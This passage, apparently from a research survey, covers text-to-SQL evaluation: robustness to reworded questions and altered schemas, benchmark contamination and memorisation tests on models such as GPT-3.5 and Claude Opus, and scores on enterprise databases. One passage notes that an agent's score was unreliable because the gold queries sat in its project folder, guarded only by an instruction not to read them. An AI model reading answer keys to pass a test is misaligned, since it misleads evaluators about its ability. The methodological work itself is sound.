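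- A column name can look like an SQL operation. One stadium table has a column called `average`, and a parser may try to compute an average instead of reading it.

On the 265 altered examples alone, RAT-SQL with BERT scored 19.6%. It did best on values written differently (41.1%) and worst on names split over two columns (3.9%). Spider's training set contains similar cases, and the parser got 92.0% of a sample of them right. It had evidently fitted the training examples without learning the general rule. For instance, "from old to young" usually goes with an age column in training, and parsers also chose descending order for dates of birth, which puts the youngest first.

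### Seventeen separate changes in Dr.Spider

Dr.Spider covers many more changes, with a separate test set for each. Of its 17 sets, three alter the database, nine reword the question, and five change a detail of the query along with the matching words in the question. The 17 sets contain about 15,000 pairs of original and altered examples in total. The table gives execution accuracy before and after some of the changes for T5-3B with PICARD, fine-tuned on Spider, and for Codex, prompted without fine-tuning.

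| Change | Example | PICARD | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column renamed with a synonym | `country` becomes `nation` | 73.0 → 56.5 | 68.9 → 62.0 |
| Column name abbreviated | `ranking_points` becomes `rank_pts` | 74.9 → 64.7 | 70.2 → 68.6 |
| Same facts stored in another form | `age` becomes `birthyear` | 88.7 → 43.7 | 78.8 → 51.6 |
| Synonym for a column in the question | "born in" for "hometown is" | 71.0 → 57.2 | 68.4 → 54.7 |
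| Column only implied by the question | "which teachers" for "the name of teachers" | 86.9 → 64.9 | 80.8 → 51.1 |
| Value written differently in the question | "US" for "USA" | 72.5 → 53.0 | 72.1 → 59.9 |
| General rewording, as a control | new sentence structure, same key words | 79.6 → 78.3 | 76.6 → 69.7 |
| Detail of the query, average of five sets | "more than 145" for "more than 150" | 76.3 → 74.0 | 74.6 → 73.1 |
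| Average of all 17 sets | | 76.6 → 65.9 | 74.6 → 64.4 |

The control group's questions changed sentence structure but kept the words that point to columns, values and operations. PICARD lost only 1.3 points on this group, so its much larger losses on the other wording sets must come mostly from changes to those words. Codex lost 7 points on the control group, so some of its losses elsewhere come from rewording in general.

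Storing the same facts in a different form caused PICARD's largest drop and Codex's second largest, after questions that implied a column without naming it. For example, if a table lists singers' birth years instead of their ages, a system must look for the highest value rather than the lowest to find the youngest singer. PICARD sometimes still used `age` in its query, although that column no longer existed. The change also makes the task somewhat harder, so PICARD's 45-point drop is not entirely due to reliance on familiar forms.

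Codex coped better than PICARD with altered databases, especially those with abbreviated column names. Chang and colleagues suggest that Codex had seen many abbreviated schemas in the public code it trained on. Names still matter to current systems. *EGREFINE* (2026) uses renaming to raise execution accuracy rather than to test a parser, searching for clearer names for cryptic columns such as `nm` or `dt`. It puts the new names in views, which present the same data without altering the tables.

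### Whether reworded questions keep their meaning

A drop in accuracy is evidence against a system only if the altered question still has the same correct answer, and rewording can easily change the answer. When Chang and colleagues asked crowd workers to reword 100 Spider questions in five ways each, only 270 of the 500 rewordings kept the original meaning. The workers had seen a short description of the database but not its schema.

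A language model produced the test's rewordings, using the good human ones as examples. A second model and a set of rules filtered them, and annotators who knew SQL reviewed the rest, accepting 63%. Three annotators independently reviewed a sample, and their agreement was 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Crowd workers rated the final questions almost as clear as Spider's own, at 2.6 against 2.7 out of 3. But a clear rewording can still change a question's meaning. One of the human rewordings that Chang and colleagues print, for example, turns "Find all airlines that have at least 10 flights" into a request for the number of such airlines.

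The other tests also relied on people. Spider-Syn went through two rounds of review, the second by native English speakers. Gan and colleagues claim only that the gold query remains correct, and acknowledge that the meaning can shift slightly, as when "puppy" replaces "dog" in a database that has no separate entry for puppies. The recovery with supplied synonyms does not show whether the questions were fair, because a list of synonyms would also help with an ambiguous question. For Spider-Realistic, the paper's first author rewrote all 508 questions himself.

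Spider-DK tested how much knowledge it could fairly expect by asking five computer science graduate students to write a query for "how many major cities are there?" from GeoQuery. None got it right, because "major" in that dataset means a population above 150,000. Spider-DK therefore uses only knowledge resembling what Spider's training set already contains.

Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL*, automated the rewording by giving a language model the schema and the gold query for 1,000 Spider questions and having it generate ten new questions for each query. On the new questions, accuracy fell from 77.1% to 66.9% for Llama 3.3 70B, from 77.4% to 65.2% for GPT-4o mini, and from 62.9% to 42.5% for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

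These drops probably overstate the models' sensitivity to wording. To check that the new questions kept the original meaning, Safarzadeh and colleagues mainly used a numerical measure of sentence similarity, which more than 98% of them passed. But one original question asks for each continent's id, name and number of countries, and its rewording is "What is the distribution of countries across different continents?" A model that returned only names and counts would have answered the new question correctly and still scored zero.

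Rewording a question can also change the queries that newer models write. *SQLStructEval* (2026) found that the structure of GPT-5 mini's usual query changed for 180 of 200 Spider questions under at least one rewording. Listing the schema in a different order changed the structure for 128 questions, compared with 13 for Gemini 3 Pro. Queries with different structures can return the same result, so these changes are not necessarily errors.

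### Ten changes to BIRD's schemas

Dr.Spider's database changes affect only columns. *EvoSchema* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) also alters whole tables, as companies do when their needs change. It keeps BIRD's questions unchanged but adds, removes, renames, splits or merges columns or tables, and rewrites the gold query where necessary.

Four open models of seven or eight billion parameters were fine-tuned on BIRD's training set, first with only the original schemas and then with altered ones as well. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were not fine-tuned. The table gives execution accuracy for Code Llama 7B and GPT-4. It omits results for schemas with tables removed, because the questions then have no correct query.

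| Change | Questions | Code Llama, original schemas | Code Llama, altered schemas too | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,068 | 58 | 57 | 47 |
| Columns added | 846 | 57 | 55 | 46 |
| Columns removed | 1,076 | 59 | 57 | 47 |
| Columns renamed | 947 | 54 | 52 | 45 |
| Columns split | 37 | 41 | 62 | 46 |
| Columns merged | 44 | 70 | 70 | 68 |
| Tables added | 1,014 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| Tables renamed | 1,063 | 56 | 55 | 47 |
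| Tables split | 824 | 38 | 46 | 47 |
| Tables merged | 569 | 43 | 45 | 45 |

Adding or splitting tables hurt the fine-tuned models most, lowering the scores of all four by 15 to 23 points. Merging tables lowered them by 11 to 15. Splitting columns, such as a date into year, month and day, seems equally harmful, but that test has only 37 questions. Renaming lowered scores by at most 6 points, much less than in Dr.Spider. One reason is that Dr.Spider includes only questions whose queries use a renamed column, whereas EvoSchema renames columns at random.

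Each change has its own set of questions, so some sets may be easier than others, the obvious example being merged columns, with 70%. As a rough check, GPT-4's scores on added, split and merged tables were within two points of its score on the original schemas. The questions in those sets are therefore probably not much harder, and the fine-tuned models' losses come mainly from their training.

Zhang and colleagues found that added tables caused errors because the models had seen only the tables each query needed during fine-tuning, and so had learned to join every table in the prompt. When the researchers included irrelevant tables in the training prompts, Code Llama became almost as good at choosing tables on this test as it was with the full set of altered schemas, but it became worse at choosing them under the other changes. The 18-point drop therefore comes more from an unrealistic training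 setup than from difficulty with new schemas, and developers who give their models the whole schema during training should not see it.

Training on altered schemas raised Code Llama's average accuracy from 52% to 56%. It removed the loss on added tables and recovered 8 of the 20 points lost on split tables, but only 2 of the 15 lost on merged tables. Accuracy on the original schemas and on simple column changes fell slightly. Results for the other three models were similar, although Llama 3 gained only one point on split tables and lost four on the original schemas.

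Sometimes a schema change deletes the information a question needs, and the system should decline to answer. Zhang and colleagues also trained Code Llama on such cases. It then declined about 84% of the questions that had become unanswerable, but also nearly 8% of the original questions, all of which were answerable.

The altered schemas are not always natural. Language models proposed most of the changes, and about 30% of their split and merged tables were of low quality. Five annotators with SQL experience spent about 175 hours checking and correcting the test queries for these two changes, but nobody checked the training data. Even the printed examples include odd designs. One splits a table of laboratory results into `LabTest1`, `LabTest2` and `LabTest3`. Another merges patients with their laboratory results and makes the patient's number the primary key, which allows only one set of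 results per patient. A company is unlikely to choose either design, so the scores on split and merged tables may not reflect how well systems handle real reorganisations.

### Ten schemas for the same data

A more systematic way to get natural alternatives is to derive them all from one conceptual model. *Same Data, Different Schemas* (Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande, 2026) uses entity-relationship models, which describe the kinds of things in a domain, their attributes and the relationships between them, without specifying any tables. It has two such models, one for a streaming service and one for a retailer.

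A designer can turn such a model into tables in several ways. On the streaming service, some accounts belong to creators, and some creators are streamers. One table could hold all accounts, with a column for the type, or each type could have its own table. A clip's link to the live stream it came from could be a column in the clip table or a table of its own. A tag's alternative names could go in a single cell or in a separate table.

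Kanchinadam and colleagues combined these choices to produce ten schemas per domain and filled them with the same data. Some schemas follow a single common design strategy, and others mix strategies, as real databases often do. Four language models then answered 15 questions on every schema. They had only one query per question and could not look at the data. The table shows how often a model's answers agreed between two schemas, averaged over all pairs.

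| Model family | Streaming service | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 81.6 | 88.7 |
| Claude | 67.8 | 82.2 |
| GPT | 43.6 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek | 33.9 | 47.4 |

The first column includes Gemini 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5. The second includes newer versions, such as GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The retail questions were also more precise, so the models may not be the only reason agreement was higher there.

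Agreement is not accuracy, and the study has no gold queries. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p on each schema, independently of the others, and its wrong answers never coincide. Two schemas then agree only when both answers are correct:

agreement = p².

If errors never coincided, Gemini's 81.6% agreement would correspond to an accuracy of about 90%, and DeepSeek's 33.9% to about 58%. But real errors do coincide, and a model that makes the same mistake on all ten schemas would reach 100% agreement. The figures therefore measure consistency and are only a loose guide to correctness.

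Many of the inconsistencies follow directly from the design of the tables:

- In one schema, live streams share a table with other live content. Claude forgot to filter by type when it counted the clips from each stream, and returned about 2,000 extra rows.
- On that schema, Gemini named an empty value as the streamer who had hosted the most streams, because other live content has no host.
- Where creators had no table of their own, one model's query went through the table of streamers instead. It found 1,480 creators out of 2,843.
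- In a schema with a separate table for the link between clips and streams, streams without clips do not appear in that table. Claude left them out there but listed them with a count of zero in another schema.

Ambiguity in the question partly explains the last case. "How many clips were derived from each live stream?" does not specify whether to list streams that have none. Kanchinadam and colleagues had edited the questions to reduce ambiguity. They also told the models to return only identifiers, because the columns otherwise varied too much to compare answers.

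Some of the disagreement has nothing to do with the schema. For the same question, DeepSeek wrote a correct query on one schema and an incorrect query on another, although the relevant tables were identical. Each model wrote only one query per question and schema, so the study cannot separate the effect of the schema from the variation between repeated runs of the same model. Other errors came from guessing stored values, such as "clip" for "Clip". An agentic system could correct these errors by running a trial query.

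For the retailer, Kanchinadam and colleagues repeated the test with the conceptual model and a description of how the schema had been derived from it in the prompt. Disagreement averaged about 28% across the four models without these additions and about 10% with them, so much of the inconsistency came from missing information about what the tables represent. However, few companies have such documentation for their databases. Even with it, all four models gave inconsistent answers about which clothes go with the most accessories, a question that requires counting across three joined tables.

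### What these tests leave unchanged

A high score under a database split can depend on questions that happen to repeat column names, as RAT-SQL's losses on Spider-Syn show. It can also depend on how the tables are arranged. Only changing the wording or the schema alone reveals these dependencies, because an ordinary test set contains each question in one wording and on one schema.

Because these tests change only the schema or the wording, the domain stays the same. The Spider variants all use Spider's 20 development databases, mostly with the same gold queries, and EvoSchema uses BIRD's 11. None of them requires a system to work out what an unfamiliar business means by its terms or which columns its staff expect to see, so a system could pass them all and still do badly on a new company's database. The parser that Suhr and colleagues trained on Spider often failed on the older datasets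 for reasons like these.

Most of these tests also make one change at a time, while a new database combines several. One Dr.Spider set mixes different kinds of rewording in the same question, and PICARD's accuracy fell from 74.4% to 57.1% on it. The drop was larger than for most, but not all, of the single rewordings, so the separate losses cannot be added up to predict accuracy on a new database.

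If the original benchmark is public, performance may also drop after renaming or rewording because the model had memorised the benchmark. Researchers use similar alterations to detect such memorisation.

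## When the test databases were in the model's training data

A database split controls only the training examples that a benchmark supplies. That was enough for the parsers of 2018, which learned all their SQL from those examples. Language models also learn from the public web, where Spider's development questions, schemas and gold queries are available, as BIRD's have been since 2023. If a model's training data included this material, the benchmark is contaminated for that model, and a high score under the database split may partly reflect memorization.

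Researchers still sometimes treat the split as a safeguard. In August 2026, Su and colleagues wrote that Spider's separate databases ensure that the test measures generalisation to unseen schemas rather than memorisation. The split keeps the test databases out of the Spider examples used to fine-tune their models, but it can't keep them out of the web pages the models had already learned from.

### What can leak, and how

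Suppose the veterinary clinic had put its database online as a benchmark. A model's training data could then include the schema, the questions, the gold queries or all three.

A leaked schema helps little if the prompt already lists the schema, though it can fill in details the prompt omits, such as foreign keys. Leaked questions show what people ask but not how to answer them. Leaked gold queries help more, even without their questions, because they show that owners are joined to fees through `pet` and that the clinic's database records a dog as `dog`. In Chang and Fosler-Lussier's experiments with worked examples, the SQL likewise helped Codex much more than the questions did. If a question leaked together with its gold query, a model may be able to write the query from memory.

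Schemas can leak into training data even if the test questions stay secret. Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024) point out in *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models in Text-to-SQL* that BIRD and Spider draw on public sources such as Kaggle and Wikipedia. A new benchmark built from such sources may therefore contain databases older than the models it tests.

Test data can also leak through a base model that someone else has fine-tuned. In *LuthorSQL*, Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026) built a small, fast text-to-SQL model by adding two adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters, to OmniSQL 7B. They kept eight of BIRD's training databases out of the adapters' training data for testing. But OmniSQL's developers had already fine-tuned their model on all of BIRD's training set, including these eight databases.

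Test databases can also get into the training data when benchmarks overlap. Two of the Spider databases in LuthorSQL's training data, on Formula 1 and football, overlap with databases in BIRD's development set. The overlap does not seem to have raised LuthorSQL's score, which was 59.4% on all eleven development databases and 60.5% on the nine without overlap.

### GPT-3.5 on Spider and on ten new databases

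In early 2024 Ranaldi and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 had memorised Spider. For comparison they built Termite, ten handmade databases with 202 questions that had never been online. They matched it to Spider's development set in query difficulty, in how often column names are abbreviated, and in size, with 4.0 tables per database and 5.6 columns per table against Spider's 4.2 and 5.5.

As a check that Spider and Termite are equally hard, ten people who knew SQL answered 20 questions from each, picking one of three queries for every question. They averaged 91% on Spider and 94% on Termite. This makes a large difference in difficulty less likely, but choosing a query is much easier than writing one, and a difference is hard to detect when scores are this close to the maximum.

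The first experiment tested knowledge of the schemas. Ranaldi and colleagues hid a quarter of the column names in each table, removed all stored rows and asked GPT-3.5 to fill in the names. They measured

column accuracy = (number of hidden columns named correctly) / (number of hidden columns).

When asked to name hidden columns, GPT-3.5 averaged 33.4% on Spider and 13.2% on Termite. Some names are easy to guess from the rest of the table, which is presumably why Termite's score is not zero. On Spider, GPT-3.5 named every hidden column in two databases and none in at least six others.

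The higher average on Spider is evidence of leaked schemas, but a difference in language could also explain it. Most of Termite's databases have Italian names, such as `farmacia` (pharmacy) and `voli` (flights). If the columns have Italian names too, they would be harder to guess even if Spider's schemas had not leaked.

In the second experiment, GPT-3.5 wrote queries for both sets, first with the full schema and sample rows, then without the foreign keys or sample rows. Ranaldi and colleagues reasoned that a model that had memorised a database would not need this information to join its tables. They ran each predicted query on many randomly filled copies of the database and accepted it only if its results matched the gold query's on every copy. The table gives the share of correct queries, averaged over databases.

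| Difficulty | Spider, full schema | Termite, full schema | Spider, keys and rows removed | Termite, keys and rows removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90.1 | 74.0 | 91.1 | 62.0 |
| Medium | 77.2 | 67.1 | 72.7 | 63.7 |
| Hard | 48.8 | 28.3 | 48.7 | 22.7 |
| Extra hard | 30.9 | 31.1 | 29.0 | 29.0 |

With the full schema, GPT-3.5 scored 10 to 20 points lower on Termite than on Spider at every difficulty level except the hardest. Ranaldi and colleagues conclude that contamination had inflated its Spider results. GPT-3.5 could also name hidden columns in some of Spider's schemas, which is consistent with this conclusion, but the results of the two experiments do not match for individual databases. GPT-3.5 named none of the hidden columns in `singer` but answered all its easy and medium questions correctly. In `voter_1` it named all of them but got a third of the easy questions wrong.

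Removing keys and rows adds less evidence of memorisation than it seems to. The largest loss on Termite, 12 points or six of about fifty questions, was on easy questions, which use a single table and so need no foreign keys. Scores on medium questions fell slightly more on Spider than on Termite, the opposite of what memorisation would cause. On hard questions, Termite's average fell by 5.7 points, but scores changed on only three of the ten databases, and one of those improved.

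GPT-3.5 is now several generations old. Later tests have looked for more direct signs of memorisation in newer models.

### Ten rewordings of each question

A model that has memorised a question and its answer might recall the answer only when the question's wording is close to the original, in which case accuracy should fall as the wording moves away. *SPENCE* (Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Spider, BIRD and two conversational benchmarks, SParC and CoSQL.

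Given each gold query and its schema, GPT-5 wrote ten versions of the question. A program then parsed each version into a grammatical tree and counted the words it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the original question's tree into the new one. This count determined each version's rank, from 1 for the closest to the original to 10 for the most distant. A sentence-similarity score was used to filter out versions whose meaning had changed too much. Six models from OpenAI and Meta then answered the original questions and the rewordings. The newest were OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models.

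To summarise the trend, Safarzadeh and colleagues compared every pair of ranks. If C is the number of pairs in which the more distant rewording had the better result relative to the original questions, D the number in which it had the worse result, and n the number of ranks, then

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

With ten ranks there are 45 pairs. A value of −1 means that accuracy fell at every step, and 0 means no trend.

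| Benchmark | Released | Average τ | Change in accuracy at ranks 8 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | September 2018 | −0.89 | a drop of more than 10 to 15 points for every model |
| SParC | June 2019 | −0.76 | a drop for every model, more than 10 to 15 points for some |
| CoSQL | October 2019 | −0.71 | a smaller drop than on Spider |
| BIRD | May 2023 | −0.35 | close to zero |

Accuracy was lower on the more distant rewording in about 94% of pairs on Spider and about 68% on BIRD, where the trend could be due to chance for five of the six models. Safarzadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the older benchmarks leaked more into the models' training data. They argue that if the models were just bad at reworded questions, accuracy should have fallen on BIRD too, since its databases and queries are the most complex of the four benchmarks.

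Safarzadeh and colleagues ruled out several other causes. The distant rewordings were hardly longer than the close ones. Accuracy also fell with rank among rewordings that shared a similar proportion of words with the original. When Llama 4 Maverick, instead of GPT-5, wrote the rewordings of Spider, accuracy still fell steadily, but the three models tested lost only 6 to 8 points at rank 10. Safarzadeh and colleagues call the two slopes comparable, but the drop was smaller than with GPT-5's rewordings, so its size may depend partly on which model writes the rewordings.

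Changes in meaning could also explain why accuracy falls at later ranks. Annotators compared 300 rewordings of Spider questions with the originals, 100 each from ranks 1, 5 and 10, and judged just over 85% to be equivalent. A constant 15% error rate in the rewordings would lower accuracy at every rank without creating a downward trend, and the annotators found no more errors at rank 10 than at rank 1. But with 100 examples per rank, they could have missed a difference of up to about ten points, which is nearly as large as the drop in accuracy. In one printed example, the original question asks for the countries of singers over 20, but the rank 8 version asks how many countries there are.

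The rewordings of BIRD may also differ in kind from those of Spider. One BIRD question asks about schools "under the jurisdiction of the Elementary School District". GPT-5, which was given the gold query, changed this to "with a DOC value of 52", which gives the column and the code that the query needs. If many rewordings of BIRD contain such help, they could hide a drop in accuracy. Spider's questions already repeat many column names, so rewording them can add less of this help and remove more of it.

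Safarzadeh and colleagues describe the sign of memorisation as stable accuracy on close rewordings followed by a sharp fall. SParC and CoSQL show this pattern, but accuracy on Spider fell from the first rank, which does not quite fit the hypothesis either. They acknowledge that the link with age is only a correlation and that older benchmarks may differ in difficulty or style. The link is also weak evidence about leakage because it rests on four benchmarks, three of them closely related.

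### Writing the gold query without the schema

A more direct test withholds information that a model would need if it had not memorised the benchmark. Memon and colleagues wanted to pair LuthorSQL, a small model, with Claude Opus 5.5, which would answer the questions LuthorSQL was unsure about. Before relying on Opus's benchmark scores, they checked how much of the benchmarks it had memorised. They asked it to write queries given only a question and the database's name, without the schema or access to the data. A model that had never seen the clinic's tables could name `visit.fee` only by guessing.

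The table gives the results in percent. The BIRD training questions come from the eight databases that LuthorSQL's adapters had not been trained on. Mini-Dev is a sample of BIRD's development set, and Spider-Realistic is one of the reworded versions of Spider.

| | Spider-Realistic | KaggleDBQA | BIRD, training | BIRD, Mini-Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 508 | 185 | 348 | 500 |
| Gold query reproduced word for word, no schema | 92.3 | 53.0 | 48.3 | 58.4 |
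| Execution accuracy, no schema | 94.7 | 79.5 | 79.3 | 86.2 |
| Execution accuracy with the database | 92.7 | 76.2 | 80.2 | |

Opus scored about as well without the database as with it, so an ordinary test on these benchmarks cannot show whether Opus understood the schema, however the data is split.

Chance cannot explain so many exact matches. Some of BIRD's column names are almost impossible to guess, such as `Percent (%) Eligible Free (K-12)` in its schools database. Opus also reproduced conventions specific to individual datasets, such as how their queries abbreviate table names. For comparison, *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) counted exact matches for open models from 2024 on BIRD's development set. Although these models had the schema, they matched the gold query in only 4.2% to 5.6% of cases, and the older Code Llama models in about 2.3%.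 Beskorovainyi notes that such low rates are evidence against wholesale memorisation but not against subtler exposure.

A benchmark can thus be badly contaminated for one model and much less so for another, which also limits what the rewording test can show about BIRD. The stable scores on that test may mean that the six models tested had not memorised BIRD, but BIRD had certainly leaked into the training data of Opus 5.5.

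Memon and colleagues tested separately whether Opus had memorized the questions. They cut each question in half and asked Opus to complete it, giving the dataset's name in some runs but not in others. Each figure is the number of exact completions out of 100.

| | Spider-Realistic | KaggleDBQA | BIRD, training | BIRD, Mini-Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset named | 22 | 66 | 77 | 91 |
| Dataset not named | 16 | 4 | 8 | 25 |

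The higher scores in the first row must come from memory, because a model cannot work out how a particular question ends from the dataset's name. The results for Spider-Realistic also show that questions and queries can leak to different degrees. Opus reproduced few of the reworded questions but more than nine in ten of the gold queries, most of which are the same as in the original Spider. Rewording a question therefore does not reliably prevent a model from recalling the gold query.

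### Memorisation alongside real ability

A model that can recite an answer may also be able to work it out. Memorisation raises a score only on questions that the model would otherwise get wrong. Let g be the share of questions that a model can answer by reading the database, and m the share whose gold query it can recall. If recall is equally likely on questions that it could and could not have answered otherwise, then

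accuracy = g + m(1 − g),

and the inflation is m(1 − g). Suppose that a model can recall half of the gold queries. If it could answer 40% of the questions without recall, its score rises by 30 points to 70%. If it could answer 90%, its score rises by only 5 points to 95%. The same degree of memorisation thus distorts the scores of weak models much more than those of strong ones.

Wrong gold queries limit how far this inflation can shrink, because a model usually has to reproduce the mistake to be marked correct. BIRD's maintainers revised their development set in 2025, which changed the correct result for 83 questions. Opus, choosing from a list of LuthorSQL's candidate queries, matched the old result on 39 of them and the new one on 26. LuthorSQL alone matched the old result on 15 and the new one on 24. If Opus had memorized the original gold queries, that would explain the difference, but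 83 questions are too few to be sure.

To test Opus without recall, Memon and colleagues had another company's model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rename every table and column in the eight BIRD training databases and reword the questions. A memorised query would then fail because the tables it names no longer exist. They ran Opus as an agent that could inspect the schema and try out queries, using 177 questions on which LuthorSQL was uncertain. Opus answered 129 correctly with the new names and 128 with the original ones.

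Opus therefore did not need the memorised names. But it might still have remembered a query's structure, such as which kinds of facts to join and what to count, and filled in the new names after looking at the schema. Memon and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The agent also had LuthorSQL's candidate queries, translated into the new names, though these did not clearly raise its accuracy in other tests.

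A model cannot have memorized queries for a database created after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Memon and colleagues built eight such databases from public records dated July 2026 or later, after Opus's cutoff. The records cover food and drug recalls, earthquakes, weather alerts, house sales in England and Wales, World Cup matches, crimes and traffic accidents in Chicago, and Formula 1 races. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote the questions and gold queries, and other language models checked them. Opus answered 97.4% of the remaining 227 questions correctly in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 95.6% when called directly through Anthropic's API.

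These scores show that Opus can query databases whose gold queries it has not memorised. They may overstate how well it does so, however:

- The questions often name columns or codes, and Memon and colleagues consider them easier than BIRD's.
- The checking models rejected 13 of the 240 candidate questions. Memon and colleagues did not record which models these were, and they may have been versions of Claude, which could favour questions that Opus answers in the same way. Counting all 13 as errors lowers the 97.4% to 92.1%.
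- An author checked only 20 of the questions by hand, though all 20 were correct.
- The records are new, but agencies such as the Chicago police have published similar ones for years. Opus may have known many of the column names.

The gap between these scores and the 77.3% that the same agent got on 796 questions from the eight BIRD training databases does not measure contamination. Opus did about 20 points better on the databases it had never seen, but the BIRD questions are harder, and some of their gold queries are wrong. The 77.3% is also unreliable because the gold queries in that run were in the same project folder as the agent's files, and the only safeguard was an instruction not to read them. In later runs, the agent worked in a sealed environment that held only the databases and the query tool.

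The way the model is run also affects its score. On 348 other questions from the same BIRD databases, Opus averaged 79.5% over three runs in Claude Code and 86.5% through the API. The fairest comparison therefore uses API scores for both sets, 86.5% on those questions and 95.6% on the new ones, but it still doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from that of familiarity.

We can't tell from LuthorSQL's own scores how much easier the new questions are. It got 63.2% on the 348 BIRD questions and 63.9% on the new questions, but its base model had trained on the BIRD databases and not on the new databases. The easier questions may have offset the added difficulty of unfamiliar databases.

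### Encrypted, hidden, renamed and new databases

Benchmark developers have tried four ways to keep memorised answers out of a test. One is to encrypt the data, as Ranaldi and colleagues did with Termite, and print the password in the paper. This keeps web crawlers from picking up the data by accident, while any researcher can still use it. However, someone could still decrypt the files and post them elsewhere.

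BIRD's maintainers keep the test set's questions and gold queries private and run submitted systems on it themselves. *LEAF-SQL* (2026) describes this as a blind evaluation that prevents contamination. It keeps models from learning the gold queries, as long as nobody leaks them, but models may still have seen the public sources of the databases. Outsiders also cannot tell why a score differs from the one on the development set. If leaked development questions inflated scores, systems should do worse on the hidden set, but at least two did better, possibly because the hidden questions are easier. LuthorSQL scored 68.0% on the hidden set, 8.6 points more than on the development set, and Memon and colleagues could not explain the gap. RSL-SQL, an older system based on GPT-4o, scored 68.7% on the hidden set and 67.2% on the development set, according to *LEAF-SQL*.

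Encrypted and hidden test sets are also exposed when a model runs only on its developer's servers, because testers have to send the schemas and questions there. Protection then depends on what the company does with them.

Renaming tables and columns takes little work and can be done with any existing benchmark. It also allows the cleanest comparison, because the questions keep their difficulty and their gold queries. But it leaves the structure of the queries and the stored values unchanged, and a model may recognise both. Renaming also tests robustness, so a drop in accuracy can also mean that the new names are less clear.

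New databases give the strongest protection against recall of gold queries, but only for models whose training ended before the databases appeared. Memon and colleagues have put their 227 questions online, where they may end up in the training data of later models. A lasting test therefore needs a steady supply of new material. According to *Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026), LiveSQLBench continuously updates its databases and tasks. Scores from different versions are hard to compare, however, since a later model may score higher on a later version only because the questions have become easier. Running old and new models on the same version avoids that problem, but the newer model may have seen the data in training.

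## Accuracy on working databases

Spider's databases are small, and its annotators spelled out abbreviated column names. Working databases are rarely so tidy. If the veterinary clinic belonged to a national chain, the fee for a visit might be stored in one of several columns with names like `AMT_2`. The database might not specify which tables join to which, and "active client" might be defined only in a staff manual.

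Chen, Wenz and colleagues (2024) built the *BEAVER* benchmark from the private data warehouses of an academic institution, a research laboratory and a residential facility, and had greatly enlarged it by May 2026. The warehouses hold 812 tables in all, with an average of 869.4 columns per database.

One BEAVER question is about rooms in "the Stata building". The room table identifies buildings only by a key, so a system has to find the Ray and Maria Stata Center in another table and use its key, 32, in the query. It must also work out that `FCLT_ROOM_KEY` in the room table matches `MEET_PLACE` in the course catalogue, although no foreign key connects them. The gold query is over 100 lines long.

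The table gives Chen and colleagues' averages for four benchmarks. The last column shows how many other tables a database table can join with. A higher number means more ways to choose a wrong join.

| Benchmark | Tokens per gold query | Joins per query | Levels of nesting | Possible joins per table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 22.0 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| BIRD | 37.3 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Spider 2.0 | 144.5 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
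| BEAVER | 316.7 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 9.8 |

Working databases also use different dialects of SQL. Spider and BIRD mostly use SQLite. Of the 547 questions in Spider 2.0-Lite, 214 are for BigQuery, 198 for Snowflake and 135 for SQLite. A query that runs on one of these systems may fail on another.

### Scores on BIRD, Spider 2.0, BEAVER and LiveSQLBench

DIN-SQL, the prompting method that reached 85.3% on Spider with GPT-4, scored 55.9% on BIRD with the same model, according to Su and colleagues. With the newer GPT-4o, it scored 0% on Spider 2.0-Snow. Later systems have scored far higher on BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow, but not on BEAVER. Scores in the table are in percent.

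| Benchmark | Source of the databases | What the system gets besides the question | Early score | Best score found for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | public datasets | schema, data, a note with the knowledge needed | 40.1 (ChatGPT, 2023) | 82 |
| Spider 2.0 | business applications, many in the cloud | schema, data, documentation | 21.3 (o1-preview, 2024) | 90.3 (Snow set) |
| BEAVER | three private warehouses | schema and data | | 10.8 |
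| LiveSQLBench | the BIRD team's own collection | schema, data, a linked set of definitions | | 40.2 |

Systems come closest to human accuracy on BIRD, where humans score 92.96%. *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaderboard scores rose from just below 70% in 2024 to 82% in August 2026. It also places frontier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 in the mid-80s, but those scores are for Arcwise-Plat-SQL, a set with expert-verified answers, so they are only loosely comparable with the leaderboard. The paper's own model passed 92.96% on that set by writing 16 queries per question and choosing one that gave the most common result. The comparison with humans is not exact either, because the human figure comes from BIRD's original data.

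A commercial system, Native mini, leads Lei and colleagues' Spider 2.0-Snow leaderboard with 90.31%. The newest models the leaderboard lists date from late 2025. Much of the progress came from the software around the model. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 25.78% in Spider-Agent, the benchmark's own basic agent, and 61.43% in WindAgent, from the Chinese company Meituan. The model's prior familiarity with the databases was the same in both agents, so it can't explain the difference.

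However, the top scores are a poor guide to performance on a new database. Lei and colleagues released the gold answers in December 2024 so that developers could score their own systems, but this also lets developers adjust their systems to these questions. Jin, Choi and colleagues found annotation errors in 66.1% of the Snow set, so a score of 90% probably includes some agreement with wrong answers. General models that have not been adjusted to the questions seem to do much worse. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 50.6% on the Lite set, according to Interfaze's *Spider-2.0-Lite* leaderboard. Interfaze ran these tests itself and sells the system it ranks first, at 52.9%.

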